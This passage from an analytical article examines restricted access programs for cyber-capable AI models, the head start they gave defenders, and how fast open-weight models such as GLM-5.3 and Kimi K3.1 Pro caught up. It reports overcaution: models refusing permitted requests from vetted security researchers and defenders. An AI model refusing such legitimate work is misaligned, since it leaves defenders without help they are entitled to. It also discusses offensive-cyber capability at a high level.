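
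This case shows that safeguards can help an attacker in a direct contest. The attacking agents ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, while the defenders had to use models with safeguards. In a Reuters article, Soni and Singh reported fears that such restrictions could drive customers from American AI companies to Chinese ones.

Other defenders had milder versions of the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Even security researchers already in a program, with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, had complained of persistent refusals. Boyle, in *Anthropic's Broken Cyber Verification Program*, called on the security community to speak up about the earlier version of Anthropic's program.

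The largest group to lose access lost it because of the US government. More than 100 security experts, including leaders from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic's models. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that the experts called the Mythos models good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said Chinese models were only months behind. If they are right, taking a model away from defenders is certain to hurt them and would delay attackers only briefly.

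The companies have responded mainly by adjusting their programs. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber addressed the researchers' feedback. In OpenAI's own test, the model completed 95 percent of advanced requests, up from 57 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and says it is still reducing mistaken refusals, which even approved users can encounter.

These changes help defenders who apply in advance. During a break-in, even Anthropic's two-day target for the Defense tier is a long time, since Hugging Face's intruders did their damage within days. Brockman advises organizations to get approval and practice using AI for investigations before they need it. That is good advice, but small organizations without security staff are the least likely to follow it. A safer arrangement would also let AI companies approve victims of an attack within hours.

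### How long the head start lasted

Both companies say they restrict access partly to give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months, and in August, Brockman said open-weight models were only a few months behind. Open-weight models matter most here because no developer can withdraw them once they are released.

The gap was already closing by then. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had matched leading US models in two outside tests of finding vulnerabilities and investigating attacks. Those US models were already available to the public, so the result did not yet end the Glasswing partners' lead.

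Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on August 14 and copied part of the American approach. It gave selected security partners access first and delayed publishing the model's parameters by two weeks. Two weeks is long enough to find some flaws, but too short for an organization that installs patches once a month to fix them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over the model after publication.

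Researchers disagree about how good GLM-5.3 was. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks it reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which would mean the first partners' lead lasted less than five months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's cyber index matched those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

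The skill being tested may explain much of the difference. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. It may have caught up in finding flaws while still lagging in exploiting them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in March.

AISI's practice networks provide the clearest evidence. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model Anthropic released in June with one the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, whose parameters Moonshot published in November. The two models performed about equally on three new networks, and AISI calls Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, and it thinks the July estimate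 still broadly holds.

Moonshot's model arrived five to six months after Anthropic's June forecast, so one company reached this level slightly before the earliest date Anthropic gave. Anthropic predicted that "many" companies would reach it, and the forecast period runs until June 2027.

The head start was much shorter for defenders who got access later. The table treats it as ending in November, when Moonshot published its parameters. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, the head start ended in late August, and the last group to get access had none.

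| Defenders | First access to a Mythos-class model | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | April 7 | 7 to 8 months |
| About 150 added partners | From June 2 | 5 to 6 months at most |
| Anthropic's business customers, through code scans | August 21 | 2 to 3 months |
| Others who joined the Cyber Verification Program | From October 6 | 1 to 2 months at most |

Anthropic reasonably gave access first to the organizations with the most important software. But many of those who most needed extra time, such as volunteer maintainers, were among the last to join. Even the longest head start was short compared with the work. By early November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

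Lambert doubts that the restrictions prevented a catastrophe. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. He still mostly holds his view, but he is nervous about it and expects a difficult period of adjustment.

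Even if GLM-5.3 did equal Mythos Preview, a quiet month after its release can't show what attackers would have done with the same abilities in April. By September, Glasswing partners had spent months fixing flaws, which may partly explain the quiet. Black October is ambiguous too, because disclosing a vulnerability alerts attackers to it but also lets defenders fix it.

Defenders with trusted access can also keep a lead by moving to newer models. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest practice network, while GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the difficult Zero Energy network in every run. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, as AISI estimates, they will reach Astra's level between March and June 2027. Until then, Daybreak Red customers can use Astra with fewer refusals to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Individual maintainers will have less time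 because they are still waiting for OpenAI to give them that access.
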